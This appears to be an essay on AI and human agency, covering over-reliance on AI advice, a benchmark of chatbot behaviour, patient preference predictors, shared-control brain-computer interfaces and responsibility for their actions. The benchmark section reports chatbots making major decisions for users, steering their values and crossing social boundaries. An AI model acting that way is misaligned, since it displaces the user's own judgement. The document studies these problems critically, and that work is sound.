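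### Practising without the machine

Even if an AI tool is designed to make a doctor think, her ability to do so without it may decline over the years. Buijsman and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, like the training that pilots must repeat, though not for every skill. Mental arithmetic can decline safely because calculators are very reliable and their serious failures are easy to spot, but neither is true of AI in high-risk work. Learners probably need unaided practice most. A programmer who never writes code may not understand programs well enough to judge what a model has written.

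Margondai and colleagues draw similar advice from a theory of how people surrender and recover autonomy. They distinguish a person's readiness to think for herself at a given moment from her underlying skill at doing so. She can regain the readiness by shutting out the AI's output for a while, but the skill takes weeks or years to build or lose. Their boldest prediction is that people keep most of the skill until their accumulated reliance on AI passes a threshold, after which the skill falls sharply.

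The extreme case is what they call *preference inversion*, in which a person prefers to delegate a task, can no longer do it to the required standard, and denies or discounts the loss. She might well pass Frankfurt's test, since she is content with her wish to delegate. Someone who knows what she has given up and thinks delegating is worthwhile doesn't have preference inversion.

Margondai and colleagues want AI systems to include a *recovery mechanism*. When the user asks for it, the system stops supplying information, gives her quiet time to think, and hands the decision back. She becomes fully responsible for the outcome only if she has regained the ability to make the decision. Otherwise the developers and the organisation using the system share the responsibility, so that the blame doesn't automatically fall on whoever acted last.

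Only some of this has support. Unused skills do decay, and Buçinca and colleagues showed that forcing designs reduce over-reliance within a session. Margondai and colleagues accept that no intervention has yet been shown to prevent long-term loss of skill, and that their threshold is untested. They propose to test it by following matched groups with and without AI and having both work unaided from time to time. Skill should drop suddenly if the threshold exists, so a steady decline would count against it. The researchers would have to analyse each person separately, because the group average could look like a smooth slope if people reached their thresholds at different times.

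When the AI is good, practising without it also means worse care for the patients a doctor sees that way. The Swedish screening arrangement reduces this problem because the radiologist reads every scan without help and each patient still gets the AI's reading.

### How much support do chatbots give?

Most people who want advice from AI ask a general chatbot rather than a specially designed system, and the chatbot's behaviour depends on how its developer trained it. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) chose six behaviours that they think support a person's agency and tested 25 language models on them.

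| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a dense paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision and says they will act on it | 39.2% |
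| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

A language model generated 500 tests for each behaviour, and another scored each reply by deducting points from ten. When a user asked for a major decision, models typically expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action. Anthropic's models scored highest on leaving such decisions to the user, averaging 59.5%, while xAI's averaged 17.8%. But Anthropic's scored lowest on avoiding value manipulation, with 25.1%. In those tests, for example, a user might care a great deal about palindromes, and the model loses points if it steers them towards money instead.

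Whether steering of that sort harms anyone's autonomy is debatable, since a friend might also ask whether you really want to lose money over a palindrome. To check the scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. The scoring model's scores matched the average human rating moderately well, and better than individual raters' scores matched the average of the others. This is evidence for the scoring, but it also shows how much people disagree about what supports agency. Each test is a single exchange, so the benchmark can't detect influence that builds up over months.

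Newer models weren't consistently better. GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude 4.1 Opus scored between 62% and 81% on clarifying questions, while 12 older models scored under 10%. But on social boundaries, Claude models' scores fell from around 90% in version 3.5 to between 12% and 24% in version 4. The newest models tested all date from 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Because scores changed so much between versions, these results are a poor guide to how current chatbots behave.

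### Predicting what a patient would choose

An unconscious patient can't weigh evidence or answer questions, so relatives usually have to say what she would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues found that they were right about 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a computer to predict a patient's wishes from those of similar people. In 2024, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a *personalised patient preference predictor*, a language model trained on the patient's own material, such as her messages and past treatment decisions.

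Critics of the earlier proposal argued that statistics about other people don't capture this patient's reasons. Training a model on her own words reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The model might predict correctly because people who write like her tend to refuse ventilators, much as the wolf detector succeeded by responding to snow.

Even if a predictor were always right about what Ruth would choose, its prediction wouldn't be her decision. If your neighbour knows exactly how you would vote and fills in your ballot for you, the result is the same, but you haven't voted. Deciding can also settle what a person wants. Ji's point about momentous choices applies here, because if Ruth could only find out what she wants by facing the choice, there may be nothing to predict until she faces it.

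Fischer and Ravizza require that the process behind a decision responds to reasons and that the person has made that process her own. A defender could argue that a good enough model meets the first condition because it would respond to reasons just as the patient does. The patient could go some way towards meeting the second while she is well by trying the predictor, correcting it, and signing a directive that tells her doctors when to follow it. The doctors would then be carrying out her decision about how other people should choose for her, but the choice of treatment would still be their best guess at what she wanted. That may be good enough, because the alternative is a relative's guess.

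None of this justifies using a predictor in place of a patient who can still decide. Using one only to advise her is also risky, because a patient who is told what she "would" choose may choose it for that reason.

### Ruth's consultation, redesigned

Ruth can still decide for herself, so her doctor doesn't need a prediction. He could arrange the consultation about her drug like this:

1. A few days beforehand, and before she consults any AI, Ruth writes down what she hopes the drug will do for her, how much sickness she will accept, and which way she is leaning.
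2. Her doctor draws up the list of options, and a colleague checks it for gaps. Here the lower dose, which the chatbot left out, should reappear.
3. The AI system forecasts the effect of each option on her disease and her sickness, with the evidence for and against. It warns her if few patients in its data resemble her, which is likely, since not many people with ALS also have a stimulator for depression.
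4. The system doesn't say which option is best. It asks about conflicts instead. If she wrote that she would accept two bad days a month but is leaning towards the full dose, it asks her which of these has changed.
5. Ruth compares her conclusion with what she first wrote, and tells her doctor what changed her mind, if anything did.

Nobody has tested this combination. Answering first has the best support, although the experiment behind it was about ingredients in a meal. The evidence for withholding recommendations is mixed, but it concerns accuracy. Ruth still gets the forecasts, which are the part that can be accurate. The case for the warning and the questions rests more on argument than on trials.

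Effort is a more serious problem for Ruth than it was for the people in these experiments. She composes every sentence through a decoder and tires easily, so her doctor should spread the steps over two visits and ask few questions. If she then asks for his recommendation, he should give it. By then she knows what she wants from the drug and can judge whether his advice would help her get it.

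## When AI completes a brain signal, how much of the result is the user's?

Ruth still gives her answer through a decoder, with a language model helping to write it, however well her doctor arranges the consultation. People who steer a cursor or a robotic arm with brain signals often share control with an AI too, because the signals are too noisy for smooth movement. Engineers usually blend the user's movement command with one from the AI, while for speech they use Bayes' rule to combine the brain signal with a language model. Both methods are simple enough to work through by hand, which shows when the user's signal determines the result and when it has little effect.

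### Blending two commands

Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*, showed that many methods of helping a person operate a robot amount to the same calculation:

u = (1 − α)·u_user + α·u_AI

Here u_user is the movement the user commands, and u_AI is the movement the AI computes toward the goal it has inferred. The weight α ranges from 0, where the user has full control, to 1, where her command has no effect.

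Suppose the user commands a movement to the right, (1, 0), the AI commands a movement straight ahead, (0, 1), and α is 0.7. Then:

u = 0.3·(1, 0) + 0.7·(0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

The device moves at an angle of arctan(0.7/0.3), or about 67 degrees, from the direction the user commanded. If both commands had pointed right, it would have moved right at any value of α. The weight therefore matters only to the extent that the two commands differ.

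To go right despite the AI, she would have to push backwards about 2.3 times (0.7/0.3) as hard as the AI pushes forwards. If the interface limits both commands to the same speed, she can't push that hard while α and the AI's goal stay the same.

Dragan and Srinivasa prove that blending never leaves the robot stuck in one position whatever the user commands, unless the AI's command always exactly cancels hers or the AI takes full control and holds the robot still. But a robot that ignored its user and kept heading for the wrong cup would also satisfy this guarantee, because it would still be moving. In practice, the user depends on the AI to revise its goal when she resists.

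### How the AI infers the goal

The simplest method is to assume that the user wants the nearest object. Dragan and Srinivasa call this "amnesic" because it ignores how the hand got to where it is. Their better method uses Bayes' rule to compare how well each possible goal explains the path so far:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) · P(goal)

The last term is the probability of the goal before the user moved. To calculate the other term, they assume that people take fairly efficient routes, so a path becomes exponentially less likely as the detour it implies gets longer.

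For example, suppose a tissue box is 40 cm from where the hand starts and a cup is 50 cm away. The user moves the hand 20 cm, which leaves it 30 cm from the tissues and 31 cm from the cup. The tissues are still nearer, but reaching them this way would take 50 cm in all, 10 cm more than the direct path, while reaching the cup would take 51 cm, only 1 cm more. If every extra 10 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, and the two goals were equally likely at the start, the probability that the user wants the cup is now about 0.71.

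The AI then has to decide how much to help. Dragan and Srinivasa tested two settings with eight students, who operated a robot arm by moving their own arms. The "timid" setting raised α as the AI became more confident but never gave it full control. The "aggressive" setting gave it full control once its confidence passed a threshold. Aggressive help saved time on hard tasks when the AI had the right goal, but tasks took much longer when it had the wrong one. They estimate that aggressive help is faster overall only if the AI is wrong in less than 16% of cases.

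Aggressive help also made it harder to infer the user's goal from their steering, because users steered less precisely when the robot was handling most of the task.

Later researchers have tried to give control back to the user where it matters most. In *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies*, Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice (2021) trained a system to give the human more control at *decision points*, where the robot could sensibly do more than one thing, such as pass an obstacle on either side or reach for either of two objects. Between decision points, the robot steers more because the user has less to decide.

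The user also needs to know which goal the AI has inferred. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) describes a robot that has correctly inferred that its user wants a tissue. The most efficient path to the tissue also leads toward a cup, so she can't tell whether to keep steering or let go of the joystick. If the robot had the wrong goal, she wouldn't find out until it had moved well off course. The paper proposes that the robot move in a way that makes its goal obvious early. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026) tests a more direct solution, in which the robot shows or speaks the goal it has inferred. With the controller unchanged, adding this feedback improved the match between the user's goal and the robot's, and users made fewer corrections.

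### Taking over at the grasp

*Blending of brain-machine interface and vision-guided autonomous robotics improves neuroprosthetic arm performance* (Downey, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of blending with two people whose arms and legs were paralysed and who had electrodes in the brain. A camera identified the objects on a table, and the system defined a cone-shaped zone, 25 cm long, leading to a good grasping position on each. Outside these zones, the user had complete control of the arm's movement. Inside one, the AI's weight rose as the hand approached the object. By the paper's formula, the weight was about 0.01 at the edge, 0.75 halfway in and 0.999 at the grasping position.

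With help, the first participant moved a cube onto a platform in 78% of trials, compared with 22% without it. The second participant succeeded in 46% of trials with help and none without. He then tried to lift a specified cube from a pair 10 cm apart. The robot was not told which cube was the target. He succeeded in 92% of 24 trials with help and 46% of 24 without, and the arm lifted the wrong cube only once.

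Even when the AI's weight reached 0.999, the user still made the important choices. He picked the cube by moving toward it, and the hand closed only when he commanded it to. He could also pull away if the AI had picked the wrong cube, although this must have been easier early on, since almost none of his movement command was used at the end. Downey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier system in which the robot took over completely near an object and the user couldn't abort the grasp. The systems differ in this way even though the AI's weight at the moment of grasping is practically the same in both.

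### The UCLA copilot

Implants like these require brain surgery. Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) tested how far AI could make up for the weaker signal from a cap of scalp electrodes. *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (Lee et al., 2025) reports their study of four people, three without motor impairments and one with paralysed legs. Participants controlled a cursor and a robotic arm by performing or attempting movements that produced distinguishable brain signals, with a separate AI "copilot" helping them move each device.

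In the cursor task, participants had to reach eight targets and stay on each for half a second. Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis* reports that the copilot improved the paralysed man's performance 3.9-fold and the other participants' 2.1-fold. In the arm task, participants had to move four blocks to marked positions. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that the paralysed man did this in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't do it without the copilot.

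The arm's copilot used a vision model to find the blocks and the crosses that marked their destinations. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, the copilot automatically made it pick up or put down a block. Neighbouring blocks were 12 to 14 cm apart, so the user had to steer quite close to one of them, and the AI couldn't simply choose for him. But unlike Downey's participants, he had no separate say over whether to grasp, so the arm would pick up a block even if it was only passing over it on the way to another.

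A simpler version of the arm task, with one block per trial, shows how much this rule helped. The paralysed man succeeded in 0 of 32 trials without the copilot and 10 of 32 with it, while the other three went from 25 to 63 successes in 80 trials. Although he still failed most of these trials with help, he could finish the four-block task because it let him correct mistakes, such as by moving a block he had put on the wrong cross.

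It is harder to judge how much of the cursor's success was the user's. Lee and colleagues trained the cursor copilot, a small neural network, by trial and error for 1.2 million steps. The eight targets were evenly spaced on a circle around the starting point. An AI system that has learned such a regular layout can help a great deal by steering toward the most likely target. The 3.9-fold gain may therefore depend heavily on the layout, and it doesn't show how well the copilot would work on an ordinary screen with dozens of things to click.

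Lee and colleagues ruled out one way the system could succeed without decoding the user's intended movement. Scalp electrodes also pick up electrical signals from eye movements, so a decoder might learn where someone is looking instead of which movement they are attempting. To prevent this, the researchers trained the decoder on a task in which the prompt "left leg" could appear in any direction. They then confirmed that the decoder's internal activity did not predict the target's position better than chance.

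The results come from a selected group. Two other people with paralysed legs took part for a day, but their attempted leg movements didn't produce signals the decoder could use. A copilot can't help someone choose a block if the signal carries no usable information about which one they want.

### Completing a sentence

In a speech decoder, Bayes' rule multiplies how well the brain signal fits each candidate sentence by how likely the language prior makes that sentence:

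P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) · P(words)

Suppose Ruth tries to say "stop treatment". The brain signal is noisy, and favours "stop" over "start" by only 0.6 to 0.4. In the text that trained the language model, people start treatments more often than they stop them, so the prior favours "start" by 0.8 to 0.2. The calculation is:

- "stop": 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12
- "start": 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32

Dividing by the total of 0.44 gives "start" a probability of 0.73. The system outputs "start treatment", although the signal from Ruth's brain favoured "stop". The system would output "stop" only if the signal favoured it by more than 4 to 1.

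The mathematics here is sound. Suppose people in Ruth's position produce 100 such sentences, and they mean "start" in 80 and "stop" in 20, as the prior predicts. If the signal points to the right word 60% of the time, a decoder that used only the signal would get 60 sentences right, including 12 of the 20 that should say "stop". With the prior, the decoder gets 80 right by outputting "start" every time, which leaves users unable to say "stop".

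A language prior helps users say common things. Its errors occur mainly when someone wants to say something unusual, such as refusing a treatment that most patients accept. An overall accuracy score can hide these errors because unusual sentences are a small part of the total.

A clearer signal largely solves this problem. If the signal favoured "stop" by 0.95 to 0.05, "stop" would have a probability of 0.83 with the same prior. Ruth's control over her words therefore depends heavily on how good the decoder is.

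### How good are speech decoders?

Speech decoders have improved quickly. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a review of implants, describes one that produced 78 words per minute with a quarter of the words wrong. Another, at 62 words per minute, got 23.8% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, but 9.1% wrong when the researchers limited the vocabulary to 50 words. A small vocabulary is an extreme prior, since it gives every other word a probability of zero, and it reduces errors by limiting what the user can say.

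An earlier version of Casey Harrell's system reached 97.5% accuracy with a 125,000-word vocabulary. Accuracy and speed depend on how he speaks. In tests, Card and colleagues measured over 99% accuracy at about 31 words per minute when he tried to speak aloud, and 96.5% at about 50 words per minute when he silently mouthed the words. He came to prefer the silent method because it takes less effort.

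After he stops speaking, the system searches the whole sentence again with a larger language model, and an even more powerful model ranks the candidates. This usually takes about two seconds, and the final sentence can differ from the words he watched appear. In the 23,566 sentences he corrected, he changed 12.7% of the words.

Card and colleagues retrain the decoder on everyday sentences that their participant has confirmed as correct. This is sensible as long as he rates strictly, which he does. If a tired user confirmed sentences that were only close to what she meant, she would train the decoder to repeat its substitutions.

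### Changing the signal or changing the AI

The user's share of the result can't be expressed as a percentage. The blending weight doesn't measure it, since Downey's participant still controlled which cube he lifted at a weight of 0.999. Comparing results with and without the AI doesn't measure it either. The paralysed man at UCLA couldn't move the blocks without the copilot, but the copilot couldn't have determined which block to move without him. The success depended on both, so it can't be divided between them, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

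A better question is what would have come out if the user had meant something else. To answer it, researchers can change the brain signal while keeping the AI fixed, or change the AI while keeping the signal fixed. Here is what Bayes' rule gives for Ruth's sentence, with the probability of the winning word in brackets:

| Brain signal | Prior favours "start" (0.8 to 0.2) | Prior favours "stop" (0.8 to 0.2) |
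|---|---|---|
| Weakly favours "stop" (0.6) | "start" (0.73) | "stop" (0.86) |
| Weakly favours "start" (0.6) | "start" (0.86) | "stop" (0.73) |
| Strongly favours "stop" (0.95) | "stop" (0.83) | "stop" (0.99) |
| Strongly favours "start" (0.95) | "start" (0.99) | "start" (0.83) |

When Ruth's brain signal is weak, changing the language model's prior reverses the output but changing the signal doesn't, so the model determined the word. When the signal is strong, the output depends on the signal instead, so the choice was Ruth's. This reasoning applies the tracking condition from the debate on human control to a single word.

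In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with a simulated robot arm. They took brain recordings from monkeys reaching in different directions and used a short stretch of each recording to tell the arm which of three coloured cubes to pick up. The AI controlling the arm also received camera images of the scene. To stop it from working out the target from these images, the researchers had trained it on layouts in which each cube was the target once, so the scene alone gave it a one-in-three chance of being right.

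The brain signal clearly determined the arm's target. With the correct recording, the arm lifted the intended cube in 27 of 30 scenes. When the researchers replaced the recording with one for a different direction and changed nothing else, the arm never lifted the original cube. In 14 of those scenes, the arm was bound to fail because there was no cube in the new direction. In the other 16, it lifted the cube in the new direction 13 times and lifted nothing 3 times.

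They also varied the AI controller, giving one version the decoded goal as a simple label and another a richer code of 128 numbers. The arm lifted the right cube in 91 of 132 scenes with the label and 107 with the richer code, and it never lifted a wrong one with either. This change affected whether the grasp succeeded, but not which cube the arm reached for. To describe how much of the result was the user's, a list of what did and didn't depend on the brain signal is therefore more useful than a percentage. Here the target came from the monkey's brain, and the path, grip and timing came from the AI.

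The study shows that a brain signal can specify a goal for a robot. It doesn't show what using such a system would be like, because the monkeys weren't controlling the robot or even watching it. The system reads the signal once, before the arm moves, and doesn't read it again until the task is over. In some tests, it used only activity from before the animal was allowed to move. Li and colleagues suggest that a paralysed person's robot could act as soon as she forms an intention. That would be fast, but people often change their minds, and this design would leave her no time to do so.

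Speech researchers could run both tests on recordings they already have. They could give a decoder the signal for "stop" after words that make the language model expect "start", and count how often the decoder outputs "stop". Then they could decode the same recording with a language model trained on different text. If the meaning of the sentence changes, the language model supplied that meaning.

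A crude form of the second test is to remove the language model. In *Real-time decoding of full-spectrum Chinese using brain-computer interface*, a decoder for Mandarin got 61.5% of characters right from the brain signal alone and 73.1% with a simple language model. Most of the correct characters would have been correct without the language model, although the test was small and the uncertainty is wide. The 11.6-point gain is a net figure. The language model, like Maya's overrides, may have corrected many characters and spoiled some that were right. The spoiled characters matter most here because the model replaced something the user had successfully said.

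Such tests are needed because designers often aim to reduce what the user has to do. For example, *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes a robot that adjusts its share of control throughout a task as it infers what the operator wants. The researchers predict that operators will need to give less input. That is a reasonable aim for people who tire easily, but less input doesn't show that the operator is in control, because a robot that ignored the operator would need no input.

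### Bodies and spelling correctors

One reply to this concern is that something always completes our actions. When you reach for a cup, you choose the cup but not the angle of each finger joint. Li and colleagues point out that one part of the brain represents the goal of a reach before it begins, while other circuits handle much of the moment-to-moment control. A spelling corrector completes actions too, and the letter it corrects still belongs to the writer. On this view, people can own an action without controlling every detail of it.

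This reply seems right about most movements. Downey's second participant gave up nearly all control over the hand's position at the moment of grasping, but he lifted the cube he was aiming for twice as often, so he gained control over the outcome. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, recommend the same division of labour. The person sets the goals, makes the strategic decisions and steps in when something goes wrong, without having to issue constant small commands.

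But decoders differ from bodies and spelling correctors in some ways. A manufacturer can update a decoder overnight, whereas your reflexes developed along with you. You can usually see and undo what a spelling corrector has changed, and you could write without it. A person who speaks only through a decoder has no equally good way to say that its output isn't what she meant.

People also disagree about what counts as a detail. Someone who wants a drink may not care how the arm brings the cup, but someone pouring tea for a guest might care very much. Studies of what users want have produced conflicting results. Dragan and Srinivasa cite one in which people preferred to click on a goal and let the robot do the rest, and another in which they preferred manual control. They think the difficulty of the tasks explains the difference, since automation saved much more time in the first study. In their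 own experiment, however, some people chose the timid setting on easy tasks even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* also notes that users have wanted more control even where a highly automated system could outperform them. (Feeling in control and being in control can come apart, as the next section explains.)

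Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, conclude that the right amount of help depends partly on the individual user. It would make sense to let users set the amount themselves and change it from one task to the next. Harrell made such a choice when he took up silent speech, accepting a few more errors in exchange for speed and less effort.

The line between details and outcomes is hardest to draw in speech, because the words are the outcome. If the decoder writes "I'd like to stop" when Ruth attempted "I want to stop", she has lost a detail she probably doesn't care about. If it writes "start" instead of "stop", or drops her "if", it has changed her decision, even though the change in the text is just as small. A language model's probabilities don't separate these cases, because they measure how likely a word is, not how much depends on it. Ruth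 could sensibly let the decoder choose her phrasing and still insist on checking any words that affect her decision before the voice speaks.

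## Can users tell whether they acted, and who is responsible if they cannot?

Ruth can check a sentence before the voice speaks it because she knows what she meant to say. A movement is harder to check because it may be over by the time she sees it. Suppose she also steers a robotic arm with her brain signals and help from an AI copilot, and the arm spills hot tea on a visitor. The arm may have done what she attempted, the decoder may have misread her signals, or the copilot may have inferred the wrong goal.

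If a user is asked whether she caused an action, her answer will rest largely on her sense of agency, the feeling of having caused it. This feeling can be wrong, so she may believe she caused an action when she didn't, or that she didn't when she did.

### Where the feeling comes from

According to an influential theory, the *comparator model*, the brain predicts how a movement will look and feel when it sends the command, then compares that prediction with sensory feedback. If the two match, the movement feels like one's own, but a noticeable mismatch weakens this sense of agency. In *Artificial vibrotactile feedback elicits neural correlates of sense of agency*, Martín Muñoz, Berberich and colleagues (2026) infer that people who have lost sensation in a limb may feel less agency over it.

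The psychologist Daniel Wegner thought that people infer afterwards that they caused an event if they had thought of it shortly before, the thought fits the event, and they see no other likely cause. He and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 by having two people move a cursor together over a screen full of small pictures. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular picture, such as a swan. The other heard the word "swan" through headphones. Participants rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the word a few seconds before the stop than when they heard it 30 seconds before or just afterwards.

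Both theories may be right. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, distinguish an immediate feeling of agency, which the comparator model may explain, from a considered judgement about who acted. BCI users have less information to support either the feeling or the judgement. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, note that these users lack the usual sensations of movement, have less control than over their own bodies, and get more tired. Users also can't easily rule out other causes, since the decoder or the copilot might have produced any given action.

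### How researchers measure it

Researchers can ask people directly whether they felt in control. Collier and colleagues, for example, had participants rate the statement "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". But people may report what they think they ought to feel, especially if they want the device to work.

The neuroscientist Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced a less direct measure, *intentional binding*, in 2002. Participants watched a fast clock, pressed a key when they chose, and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They judged the key press to be about 15 milliseconds later, and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, than when either happened alone, so the voluntary action and its effect seemed closer together in time. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further apart.

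*Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) describes a related test with a paralysed man who had a brain implant. Electrical stimulation of his forearm moved his hand, either when the implant detected that he intended to move or at a random time. He judged both kinds of movement to have happened earlier than they did, by a median of 498 milliseconds for intended movements and 384 for randomly timed ones. His judgements varied so much that his estimate for any one movement was weak evidence of whether he had intended it.

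Some psychologists doubt that binding measures agency at all. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to show people a hand pressing a button. They found as much binding when participants only watched as when they acted, and concluded that people may perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time. John Dewey and Günther Knoblich had found in 2014 that the strength of a person's binding didn't predict their agency ratings. Binding might therefore show that someone connects a button with a tone, without showing that she feels she pressed the button. Asking a person is a better way to find out whether she feels she did something, despite the weaknesses of ratings.

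### Claiming and disowning movements

Researchers can make BCI users feel more in control by giving them false feedback. *Mine Works Better*, a study of BCIs in virtual reality, describes several examples. Vlek and colleagues found that people felt agency even when they had no control over what the device did. In an experiment by Alimardani and colleagues, people who operated a robotic avatar by imagining movements rated their sense of agency at 3.1 out of 7 when their real success rate was 80%. When the researchers added false successes that raised the apparent rate to 90%, the rating rose to 4.6. In another study, inflated feedback helped people who had been doing badly but worsened the performance of people who had been doing well.

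Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022), in *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, studied the same implanted man as Bertoni and colleagues. He attempted one of four hand movements, such as opening or closing his hand. In trials where the decoder identified the movement correctly, the researchers made the system produce either that movement or its opposite. They controlled the muscle stimulation separately from a virtual hand he saw in place of his own. After each trial, they asked whether he had generated the movement.

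| What his muscles did | What the virtual hand did | He said the movement was his |
|---|---|---|
| What he attempted | What he attempted | 100% |
| What he attempted | The opposite | 68.9% |
| The opposite | What he attempted | 52.2% |
| The opposite | The opposite | 7.6% |

When his real hand did what he attempted but the virtual hand did the opposite, he said the movement was not his almost a third of the time. When the virtual hand did what he attempted but his real hand did the opposite, he said it was his about half the time. He was much less confident about these mixed trials than about trials where everything matched. He had very limited sensation in his arm and couldn't feel the position of his fingers, so other users might rely on touch and sight differently.

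The participant didn't always give the same answer after identical feedback. Bertoni and colleagues found that his answers in the mixed trials depended partly on the timing of a brain rhythm of about eight cycles per second, a quarter of a second before the movement began. This doesn't mean that a brain recording can replace his testimony, because after Serino and colleagues removed the effects of the feedback and the type of movement, the recordings predicted at most 3% of the variation in a score combining his answers with his confidence.

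AI assistance introduces another mismatch because the device no longer does exactly what the user commands. Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to guide a robot arm to an object with a joystick. The computer blended their command with its own, using the same formula as in the previous section, and the arm moved only while they used the joystick. As the computer's share of the blend rose, the arm took shorter routes but people felt less agency. Across the trials, people tended to feel more agency when the arm took a longer route (correlation 0.52).

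The ratings also tended to fall as the angle between the person's command and the arm's movement grew, as the comparator model predicts. But Collier and colleagues cite studies in which automation increased the sense of agency. Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) found in *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* that mismatched feedback generally reduced agency, but they make an exception for mismatches that correct a poorly controlled action.

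A joystick user knows which way she pushed, but a BCI user can't see the command the decoder extracted, so she may find it harder to notice that a copilot has changed it. The joystick results may therefore not carry over to BCIs. Collier and colleagues also warn that disabled people may experience agency differently from their participants.

### What the feeling can prove

The feeling of agency may mainly reflect whether the outcome matched what the person was trying to do, which would explain both results. People given false successes felt agency because they saw the result they wanted, even though their brain signals hadn't produced it. The man with the implant usually didn't feel that he had caused movements opposite to those he intended, although his attempts had triggered them.

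A user's sincere claim that she made a movement can still be good evidence that the movement matched what she attempted. In an experiment where only the virtual hand gave useful feedback, Serino's participant claimed 93.8% of the movements that matched his attempts and 5.2% of those that were the opposite. Suppose another user answers at the same rates, and her BCI hand does what she attempts in 90 movements out of 100 and the opposite in the other 10. She would claim about 84 matching movements and at most one opposite movement, so her claims would almost always be right. But she would also deny making five or six matching movements and nine or ten opposite ones, so more than a third of her denials would be mistaken, even if she was always honest.

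The feeling is much weaker evidence that she caused the result. If a copilot chose the object she wanted, she could feel that she had chosen it even if her signal made no difference. To find out whether the signal mattered, an investigator would have to change it, as Li and colleagues did with their simulated arm. So if Ruth says she didn't tip the tea, that is a good reason to examine the arm, but it can't establish what happened.

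### Is a decoded impulse an action?

People can be responsible for things they don't feel they did. A driver who scrapes a parked car without noticing still has to pay for the damage. But to decide whether Ruth is to blame for the tea, we need to know whether she acted and what she could have foreseen.

Criminal law has traditionally defined an act as a willed bodily movement, which would exclude a threatening message that someone sends through a BCI without moving. Stephen Rainey, Hannah Maslen and Julian Savulescu argued in *When Thinking is Doing* (2020) that the law should widen this definition, because most actions through a BCI deserve the same treatment as ordinary ones. They thought some cases might differ because users can't fully control a BCI through their brain states or foresee what it will do.

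An impulse that the user would have suppressed is a particularly difficult case. Suppose the visitor says something cruel and Ruth pictures the arm throwing tea at him. Many people have had such a thought without acting on it, but some BCIs respond to imagined movements, so picturing the throw might be enough to cause it.

If the device acts before Ruth has any chance to hold back, the throw doesn't seem to be her action in the sense that matters for blame. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, the process behind a responsible action has to be able to respond to reasons against it, such as the fact that the tea is hot. The decoder has bypassed that ability. The impulse was Ruth's, just as the unwilling addict's craving is the addict's own, but having an impulse isn't the same as deciding to act on it.

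We blame people for insults they blurt out before thinking because we usually assume they could have stopped themselves, or could have learned to. Ruth may likewise deserve some blame if BCI users can learn to keep stray images from moving the arm and she has had months of practice, but not if no user can learn this. Whether she is to blame therefore depends partly on how quickly the device acts and how reliably trained users can stop it.

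*Understanding the Ethical Issues of Brain-Computer Interfaces (BCIs)*, a 2024 review, cites Davidoff's concern that BCIs record only a small part of the brain's activity and may not accurately reflect the user's state. A decoder might detect her impulse to throw the tea but miss the activity that would have restrained it.

### When is it negligent to trust the device?

Even if the throw wasn't Ruth's action, she may have been careless in using the arm. According to the same review, Bublitz and colleagues think a BCI user can be liable for doing something harmful through the device, failing to prevent a harmful effect, or using the device when harm was foreseeable. Ruth could be liable on the last of these grounds even if she didn't want to hurt anyone.

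Negligence generally means failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. How much care is reasonable depends on how likely and how serious the harm is, and how easily the person could avoid it. Suppose Ruth knows the arm spills one cup in 200. She could sensibly use it to drink water at her own table, but it would be reckless to have it pass boiling tea over a child.

*Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces* (Burwell, Sample and Racine, 2017) reviews a debate in which writers have compared BCI users to drivers, parents and dog owners. The dog owner is a useful comparison because she doesn't command the dog's every movement, but she knows its habits and chooses where to let it off the lead. However, a dog owner can leave the dog at home, while a person who can only speak through a decoder can't do without it, so holding that person liable for every error would in effect penalise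 her for speaking. It would be fairer to expect extra care only when a mistake could do serious harm and she has a practical way to check for it.

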